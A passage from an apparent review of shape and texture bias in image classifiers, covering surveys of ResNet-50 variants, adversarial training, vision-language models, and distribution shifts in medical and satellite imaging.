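| Modern recipe (timm B1K) | 19 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 43.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

The B1K network, with a shape bias of 19%, did better than the network with a shape bias of 81% on renditions and sketches, where shape should help most. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, two strong augmentation methods, had the best results of all 48 on corruptions, renditions and sketches. Its shape bias was 52%, but its training was unusual in so many other ways that its results are weak evidence about the effect of shape bias.

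The correlation with concepts also arises partly because some networks were trained on images similar to those in the test. Stylized-ImageNet is one of the three test sets in that group. Two of the networks had trained on stylised images and scored 91% on it, compared with 37% for the original ResNet-50.

### Adversarial training and the conflict score

Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper found that these networks did best on concepts and under attack when their shape bias was near 50%. The next table shows one series of these networks. In it, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel value during training, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last two columns come from Kim and colleagues' REFINED-BIAS benchmark, which tests shape and texture on separate images.

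| $\varepsilon$ | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Under attack (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 18.4 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 65.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 66.4 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 65.3 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
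| 8 | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy on everything, including ordinary photographs, so the peak near 50% does not necessarily mean that a network can rely on shape too much. Dividing each network's accuracy on renditions by its accuracy on ImageNet gives 47% for the original network, 57% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 64% at $\varepsilon = 8$, so the relative score keeps rising. This ratio is rough because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. The same calculation for corrupted images gives 53% or 54% in every row, even though shape bias more than tripled over the series.

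These networks also probably did not become better at recognising shapes. At $\varepsilon = 8$, shape sensitivity was slightly lower than in the original network, and texture sensitivity fell more. Adversarial training seems to change which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, without making it better at recognising contours.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) had already found that shape bias increases with the strength of adversarial training. Networks with stronger adversarial training were also more easily disrupted by random image degradations, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. A network can therefore have both a high shape bias and poor robustness.

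### Frequency biases

Gavrikov and Keuper ran the same comparison for low-frequency bias (relative accuracy on blurred images) and high-frequency bias (relative accuracy on images that keep only fine detail). Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated only with resistance to attack. Without the adversarially trained networks, it correlated moderately with every measure except in-distribution accuracy.

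More surprisingly, high-frequency bias correlated moderately to strongly with every kind of generalisation except resistance to adversarial attacks, where the correlation was negative. Most of the gain came from having a little ability to recognise images from fine detail alone, rather than none, and beyond some point the gains stopped or reversed. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9% of images this way, and people can hardly see anything in images reduced to fine detail.

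One possible explanation is that several test sets share the same frequency shortcuts, though Gavrikov and Keuper consider this unlikely for datasets that differ so much. Another is that strong augmentation improves many abilities at once. Of the 48 networks, the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the highest low-frequency bias and the second-highest high-frequency bias, so using coarse detail evidently doesn't prevent a network from using fine detail. It also had a high shape bias for a network without adversarial training.

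### Why other surveys found the opposite

When Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures with identical training settings, the more accurate networks had a higher shape bias. Kim and colleagues found both this trend and the seemingly contradictory one from the 48 ResNet-50s, using the same cue-conflict images. Replacing ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-152 raised ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 78.3% and shape bias from 24% to 29%. Training ResNet-50 with the torchvision V2 recipe instead of the original one raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3% but lowered shape bias from 22% to 19%.

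An example with invented numbers shows how both trends can be true. Suppose someone trains three architectures, each at three strengths of augmentation. Each cell gives shape bias, then accuracy, in per cent.

| Architecture | No augmentation | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20, 70 | 30, 68 | 40, 66 |
| Medium | 25, 76 | 35, 74 | 45, 72 |
| Large | 30, 82 | 40, 80 | 50, 78 |

Along each row, accuracy falls by 2 points for every 10-point increase in shape bias, so the correlation is −1. Down each column, shape bias and accuracy rise together, with a correlation of +1. The Pearson correlation over all nine networks is 0.14, which looks like no relationship.

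The result also depends on which networks are available. If developers released only the small network without augmentation, the medium one with mild augmentation and the large one with strong augmentation, a survey would find a perfect positive correlation between shape bias (20, 35 and 50%) and accuracy (70, 74 and 78%). Stronger augmentation would then appear to improve accuracy, although it does not do so for any architecture in the table.

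### Measuring each cue separately

When a single ratio measures shape and texture bias, a higher share for one means a lower share for the other. Kim and colleagues avoided this by comparing accuracy with shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, ImageNet accuracy rose with both sensitivities. For example, the torchvision V2 recipe raised shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.75 and texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.74. On the conflict test, the same network looks slightly more texture-biased than the original, even though it recognises both cues much better.

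Kim and colleagues found the same pattern within two families of larger models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The conflict test showed no clear preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models, but REFINED-BIAS showed a preference for shape in all three.

The pattern changes when the architecture varies. Among convolutional networks with similar training, more accurate ones had higher shape sensitivity but tended to have lower texture sensitivity. BagNet-33, which is limited to patches 33 pixels wide, scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, while ResNet-152 scored 0.64 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest that receptive field size explains this, because networks that draw on a wider area can combine more of an object's outline. Receptive field size had a rank correlation of 0.94 with shape sensitivity. But it mostly increases with depth in these networks, so the survey cannot separate the effects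 of the two.

Transformers that combine local and global processing also had high shape sensitivity. CMT-B, which adds convolutions to a transformer, scored 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the plain transformer ViT-B. On the conflict test, however, CMT's shape bias was only about 30%.

Kim and colleagues' clearest case against the ratio comes from quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, the networks showed a growing preference for shape on the conflict test, even though they were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture and their ImageNet accuracy was falling.

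The link between accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture still doesn't show that using both cues makes a network accurate. Sensitivity depends on how highly a network ranks the correct ImageNet class for each cue image. A generally better classifier would probably rank that class higher in either kind of image, whatever had made it better.

### The limits of a sample of released networks

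These comparisons are observational. A developer who adds augmentation, trains for longer and changes the loss function may alter both shape bias and robustness, and a correlation between the two does not show which change affected which. Comparing only networks with the same architecture removes that confounder but leaves the others.

The 48 ResNet-50s are also far from independent. The adversarially trained ones share all their settings except those of the attack, and most of the modern training recipes come from one software library. Only eight networks have a shape bias above 50%. Five of these were adversarially trained and one was trained only on stylised images, so the survey has almost no strongly shape-biased networks that are otherwise ordinary.

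A missing correlation doesn't prove that shape has no effect, either. Relying on shape might help with corrupted images while the training that produces this reliance does harm in some other way. This may have happened when Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on edge maps. Gavrikov and Keuper accept that their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal link. But their survey can refute the claim that shape bias predicts generalisation in general, because that takes only a few clear exceptions.

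### Larger training sets and human errors

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and noisy or rotated images. The models included transformers and networks trained on up to 940 million images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, and the size of the training set made the largest difference. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average. Transformers also had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, though no model reached the human level.

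More training data does not necessarily increase shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested another ResNet-50, trained with an extra 100 million images from the YFCC-100M collection. It generally performed better than the original, but its shape bias was still 21%.

The term "out-of-distribution" also means less when the training set is large, because hundreds of millions of web images probably include sketches and greyscale pictures. Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned images included any like the cue-conflict ones, but likely that CLIP had more exposure to some of the other conditions.

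They also measured error consistency, which is how much more often a model and a person fail on the same images than chance would produce. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), but not on the other twelve, which included noise, contrast changes and rotation. Texture is mostly absent from three of the five sets, which fits the idea that better use of shape makes models more human-like on those three. But people were more accurate than the models on all five, so models that became more accurate also moved closer to human accuracy.

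Most models made very similar errors, even when their architectures differed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. In support, they report that two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, agreed less than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did when both were trained on ImageNet.

CLIP's errors were unusually close to human ones, and the team tried to find out why. Training a ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels for ImageNet did not make it more robust. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did very badly on the altered images. The team concluded that CLIP's training objective and architecture have to work together, which a correlation with either one alone would not have shown.

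Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, increased the size of the model instead. Their ViT-22B has more than five times as many parameters as the largest earlier vision transformer of its type, and its shape bias was the most human-like reported until then. Wolff and colleagues list it beside other models:

| Observer | Shape bias (%) | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
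|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.43 | 72 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 0.26 | 80 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H-14) | 60 | 0.28 | 78 |
| Imagen | 99 | 0.31 | 71 |

ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP but slightly lower error consistency. A model can become more likely to answer by shape when shape and texture conflict without becoming more likely to fail on the same images as people, and vice versa.

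Error consistency tends to make a model that outperforms people look less human, whichever cues it uses. Suppose a person is right on 72% of images and a model is right on all of them. They agree on 72%, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies, so their error consistency is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the maximum possible error consistency on this benchmark peaks at 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

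### Generative classifiers

Imagen is a generative classifier, which chooses the label that makes the image most likely under its model of images, whereas an ordinary classifier computes the probability of each label given the image. Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos reported Imagen's score and suggested that either the generative objective or the noise used in training was responsible. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise and obtained a shape bias of 78%. Wolff and colleagues later showed that Imagen's low input resolution could explain its score instead.

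Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed this confounder by varying only the objective. They used a design in which one network does both jobs. If $f_y(x)$ is the network's score for class $y$ on image $x$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Adding 2 to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the image itself about 7.4 times as likely. The same scores can therefore express both what the object is and how plausible the picture is. Training maximises

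$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_{G} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{D}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{D}$ rewards correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_{G}$ rewards a good model of the images, and $c$ keeps the two on a similar scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the network is an ordinary classifier.

Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, to almost 70% in the best mixed networks. The architecture, data and input resolution were the same throughout, so the objective seems to affect the score. Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that a few patches of texture may be enough to identify a class, but a plausible picture has to be coherent as a whole. Error consistency with people was highest at intermediate values of $\alpha$ but remained below Imagen's.

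This is much better evidence about a cause than comparing Imagen with OpenCLIP, although it covers only one architecture and leaves open how the generative objective works. When the team adjusted the test images step by step to raise the plausibility the network assigned to them, shape bias rose further without retraining. The adjustment weakened fine texture and kept the overall form, much as a blur would.

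### Models that answer questions about images

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder, often one from CLIP, processes an image and a language model answers questions about it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of such models on the cue-conflict images. In one task the model chose from a list of the 16 categories, and in the other it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to a category.

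Most models answered by shape more often than by texture. When they chose from the list, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74% and averaged 62%. The average was 64% for descriptions. CLIP itself scored about 60%. GPT-4V was an outlier, with a stronger texture bias and lower accuracy.

Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of 11 vision-language models with that of each model's own vision encoder. Shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five models and lower in six, with changes ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 7.4. The difference was statistically significant in four models, two in each direction. These results give only modest support to their conclusion that adding language changes how a model uses visual cues. Much of the models' shape bias seems to come from the encoder.

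The wording of the question can matter more. The team asked models to identify either the main shape or the main texture, and used a language model to search for prompts that raised or lowered shape bias. Changing only the prompt produced shape biases from 49% to 72%, with little effect on how often the answer matched one of the two cues. Steering towards texture was often more successful than steering towards shape. The shape bias of such a model therefore depends on the question as well as the model. People in the original cue-conflict experiment were harder to steer towards texture, though they may not have recognised many of the textures.

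The newest models in that comparison include LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL-Chat 1.2+, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and Qwen-VL Max. Developers have since replaced them with far more capable systems, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models weigh shape and texture.

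## Evidence from medical, satellite and scientific images

Most experiments on texture bias use photographs of objects, and an object's shape usually defines its class even when its texture changes. Farmland in an aerial photograph is instead defined by its pattern of rows and furrows, because its outline depends on where its owner set the boundary. A network that recognises farmland by this texture is using the right cue, and training it to prefer shape could make it less accurate.

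### Which cues networks use in each field

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests, which remove one cue at a time, on 15 datasets. Five are collections of everyday photographs, such as ImageNet and sets of flowers and pets. Five are medical (stained tissue, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays), and five are satellite or aerial pictures of land. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each dataset, with random crops and mirror images as the only augmentation.

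Raw losses of accuracy are not comparable across these datasets. A network that drops to 20% accuracy is guessing if there are five classes, but still recognises a good deal if there are a hundred. The team therefore rescaled the scores so that chance is 0 and accuracy on unaltered images is 1:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

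If accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, the fraction of above-chance accuracy that remains is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.50 with five classes and (40 − 1) / (60 − 1) = 0.66 with a hundred.

| Field | Shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical images | Smaller loss than for everyday photographs | Moderate for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large loss, except on chest X-rays |
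| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller loss than for everyday photographs | Large loss on all five datasets | Clear loss |

The datasets in the medical row vary the most. The chest X-rays are already greyscale, so removing colour has no effect on them. The finding that medical networks rely on colour is therefore specific to these datasets and would not apply to most of radiology.

The retina result is also weak evidence about any cue. Accuracy averaged over the five retina classes was only 44% before suppression, so the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers the 24 percentage points between chance and that accuracy. This leaves little room for accuracy to fall when a cue is suppressed.

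Part of the difference between fields comes from how the networks were trained. Four of the five networks for everyday images started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and satellite networks started from scratch. When the satellite networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less performance from missing texture or colour and up to 7% more from disrupted shape. This narrowed the gap between the fields, but the overall pattern remained.

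The satellite result may also partly reflect reliance on shape, because a house can be only a few pixels wide in an aerial picture and a filter that smooths surfaces may erase it. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment didn't test whether texture would still be a good cue in another season or with another sensor.

### Skin lesions

In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) warn against forcing a shape bias on medical classifiers. They studied images from dermoscopy, in which doctors photograph skin lesions through a magnifying instrument. Texture here means structures inside the lesion, such as dots, streaks and pigment networks, and shape means the lesion's outline.

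The team trained and tested ResNet-50s on images reduced to one cue. For shape they kept only a filled outline, for colour they scrambled all the pixels, and for texture they made a sketch-like version, cut it into patches and discarded those containing the outline. Colour alone preserved the most performance. Of the other two cues, shape was more useful in D7P, a collection of about 1,000 lesions, and texture was more useful in the much larger ISIC archive. The team suggests that fine textures may take more training images to learn. Removing colour while keeping the other two cues reduced performance less than the colour-only results would suggest, so other cues may be able to replace one that is useful alone.

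They also trained and tested networks with either the strengths (amplitudes) or the phases of the spatial frequencies randomised. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Imagenette and Imagewoof are small subsets of ImageNet, and Imagewoof contains only dog breeds.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Amplitudes only | Phases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, eight classes | 85.9 | 52.9 | 69.3 |
| D7P, five classes | 69.1 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
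| Imagenette | 97.8 | 50.3 | 92.0 |
| Imagewoof | 92.5 | 26.9 | 81.5 |

Fourier phases alone were nearly enough to classify everyday objects, but not skin lesions. This isn't direct evidence about shape, because phases determine the position of fine texture as well as of outlines.

The warning is based on a third experiment, which tested an existing robustness method. The method gives each training image the amplitudes of another image but keeps the label of the image that supplied the phases, which should make a network rely more on edges and outlines. It lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 82.8% on ISIC and from 69.1% to 66.1% on D7P. On a two-class version of ISIC, with only melanomas and moles, it made almost no difference (88.5% and 88.6%). Using the label of the image that supplied the amplitudes instead raised accuracy on the two-class version to 89.2% but lowered it on both multi-class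 sets.

These are small effects, and the original method also lost a point on the dog breeds, so some of the harm is not specific to skin images. More importantly, Lucieri and colleagues tested on images from the same collections they trained on. Losing three points might be worthwhile if the network stayed accurate on images from another clinic and camera. Their results are a good reason not to assume that shape is the safe cue in dermoscopy, but they don't establish that colour or texture is safer.

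Skin-lesion classifiers also use shortcuts unrelated to the lesion's surface. *Skin Deep Unlearning* tries to remove the bias that surgical markings and rulers introduce into melanoma classification. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (2020) found that a network trained on images with masks that preserved the lesion's shape did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful content. A stronger shape bias would not fix such problems, because a network can also recognize a ruler by its shape.

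### A network that uses too little texture

Oh and colleagues' infrared tumour detector, which relied mostly on colour, has the opposite problem. The team imaged 51 sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients at ten infrared wavelengths, which reveal the tissue's chemistry. They then stained the same sections with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the purple and pink dyes that pathologists normally use, and photographed them. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image to identify which of 9,639 small tiles contained tumour. They tested on patients absent from training and averaged the results over 15 random splits.

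The infrared network classified 76.4% of test tiles correctly, and the stained-tissue network 83.9%. Always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%, so the infrared network improved on that baseline by roughly half as much as the stained-tissue network. The infrared images still contained the information needed to do better. When a separate network translated them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%.

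The infrared network made almost no use of spatial patterns. When the team reduced every tile to its average spectrum and retrained the network, its accuracy changed by less than half a point, while the same procedure lowered the stained-tissue network's accuracy by more than 20%.

Oh and colleagues attribute the infrared network's reliance on colour to simplicity bias combined with an unusually good simple cue. The infrared spectrum can be read from raw pixel values and is enough to classify most training tiles correctly, so few errors remain that could push the network to learn tissue structure. In support of this, they found that the stained-tissue network relied less on colour and more on texture for harder training tiles, whereas the infrared network kept relying on colour. Among networks trained on a single wavelength, those given more informative wavelengths used less fine detail.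 Compressing the ten channels to three did not help, so the number of channels is an unlikely cause.

Standard remedies gained at most 4 points. Many of them penalise colour or other simple cues, which is reasonable when the cues are accidental, but the infrared spectrum reflects real chemical differences between tumour and healthy tissue. Combining infrared with the artificial stained images worked best, at 84.7%.

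The explanation is plausible but is based on one small group of patients. The labels may also favour the stained-tissue network, because pathologists made them from stained images. Oh and colleagues do not consider the failure universal, and cite another study in which infrared networks trained with a label for every pixel benefited from spatial context.

### When the stain, scanner or hospital changes

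Pathology allows unusually well-controlled tests of real distribution shifts, because a laboratory can cut the same tissue twice or scan the same slide on two machines. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, used lung tumours from 154 patients, 63 of whom later developed metastases in the central nervous system. One laboratory prepared two batches of slides about eight months apart, from cuts 10 to 20 micrometres from each other. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict from a slide whether the cancer would spread.

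The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network assigns a higher risk to a random patient whose cancer spread than to one whose cancer did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The traditional correction adjusts the colours of the test images to match the training batch, and the generative correction redraws the images with a neural network.

| Training batch | Colour correction | Same batch | Other batch |
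|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| A | Traditional | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| A | Generative | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B | None | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| B | Traditional | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| B | Generative | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Lin and colleagues found that performance fell to near chance. The hospital and patients were the same, so neither can explain the drop. The team suspects, but did not show, that staining caused it. Batch A is visibly darker, but correcting the colour did not restore performance. Either the corrections were incomplete, as a pathologist's ability to still see differences suggests, or something else about the preparation mattered. Each test also had only 36 patients.

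The experiment also does not separate colour from texture, because the darker stain hid fine detail inside the cell nuclei and so changed the surface pattern along with the colour. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* likewise notes that staining differences can alter morphological information. Shape cues can therefore also become unreliable if a stain makes small structures hard to see.

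A network can also use surface statistics to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined slides of six cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive with contributions from many hospitals. They compared texture with Haralick statistics, which count how often a pixel of brightness $i$ lies next to one of brightness $j$. If $p(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs with those values, one such statistic, the angular second moment, is

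$$\text{ASM} = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j)^2$$

This texture statistic is 1 for a completely uniform image and falls as the pixel pairs become more varied. It and the other texture statistics differed between hospitals, and standard corrections for staining hardly reduced the differences.

A convolutional network identified the hospital each slide came from almost perfectly, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the type of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics had an average AUC of 0.623. The convolutional network therefore seems to identify hospitals mostly by how they prepare and scan their slides.

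Recognising which hospital an image came from can help a network predict a patient's outcome. In the breast-cancer data, only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose disease had progressed within three years. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 outcomes and patient characteristics, once with the same hospitals in the training and test data and once with different hospitals in each. Using different hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 that had seemed predictable no longer were.

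The drop in AUC and the texture differences between hospitals were measured, but it is an inference that the networks used texture to make their predictions, because colour and patients also differ between hospitals. Testing on unseen hospitals exposes the shortcut whichever cue the networks used.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, trained classifiers for 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour on slides from one London hospital. Averaged over the tumour types, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 82% on new slides from that hospital and 47% on slides that mostly came from 73 other laboratories. The accuracy of TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of tissue images, fell only from 93% to 87%. But the outside slides came from different patients, so harder cases may account for part of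 the drop in accuracy.

Their scanner test is better controlled. They scanned the same stained slides on three machines, trained a separate classifier on each set of scans, and tested all three classifiers on scans from one of the machines. ResNet-50 and three of the six foundation models did noticeably worse when the training scanner differed from the test scanner, while TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed fairly stable. The test shows that the scanner caused the drop, but not which property of its images matters, such as colour or sharpness.

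### Judging which cue will survive

As in the earlier example with two cues, the safer cue is the one that the distribution shift leaves intact. Whether people would use a cue does not reliably show which is safer. In medicine and remote sensing, researchers can often estimate a cue's stability directly by imaging the same tissue or land under both the training conditions and the new ones.

Suppose that some measure of texture averages 40 in healthy tissue and 60 in tumours, and a classifier puts the boundary at 50. A new scanner that adds 3 to every value does little harm. One that adds 15 moves typical healthy tissue to 55, on the tumour side. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the two averages and the new condition adds $\delta$ to both, typical tissue of one class crosses the boundary once

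$$|\delta| > \frac{|m_1 - m_0|}{2}$$

The same calculation works for a measure of shape or colour, so researchers can compare the cues before deciding which to encourage a classifier to use. It ignores variation within each class, and that variation can cause errors at smaller shifts.

An unstable cue may still be worth keeping if the change is regular enough to correct. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined tissue imaged under 91 combinations of scanner and stain, and found that changing the scanner seemed to shift a model's features by a nearly constant amount, which simple subtraction might correct. The colour corrections tried by Lin and colleagues failed, which is a reason to test any such correction on new slides first.

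AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can also fail to reveal harm from a change of scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which scanning the same slides on a different scanner changed how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, while the AUC stayed largely stable. A clinic that acts only above a fixed confidence level would then treat some patients differently because of the scanner.

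Where paired images are unavailable, holding out a whole hospital, sensor or season gives a more realistic test than a random split. In satellite images, the colour and texture of a field change between sowing and harvest, while roads and field boundaries mostly stay the same. Encouraging a classifier to rely on shape therefore makes sense for mapping roads, but field boundaries are of little use for identifying the crop. Training on images from every season is a better remedy for that task. In the tumour study by Chai and colleagues, adding 121 outside slides to the 835 training slides significantly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on slides from other laboratories.
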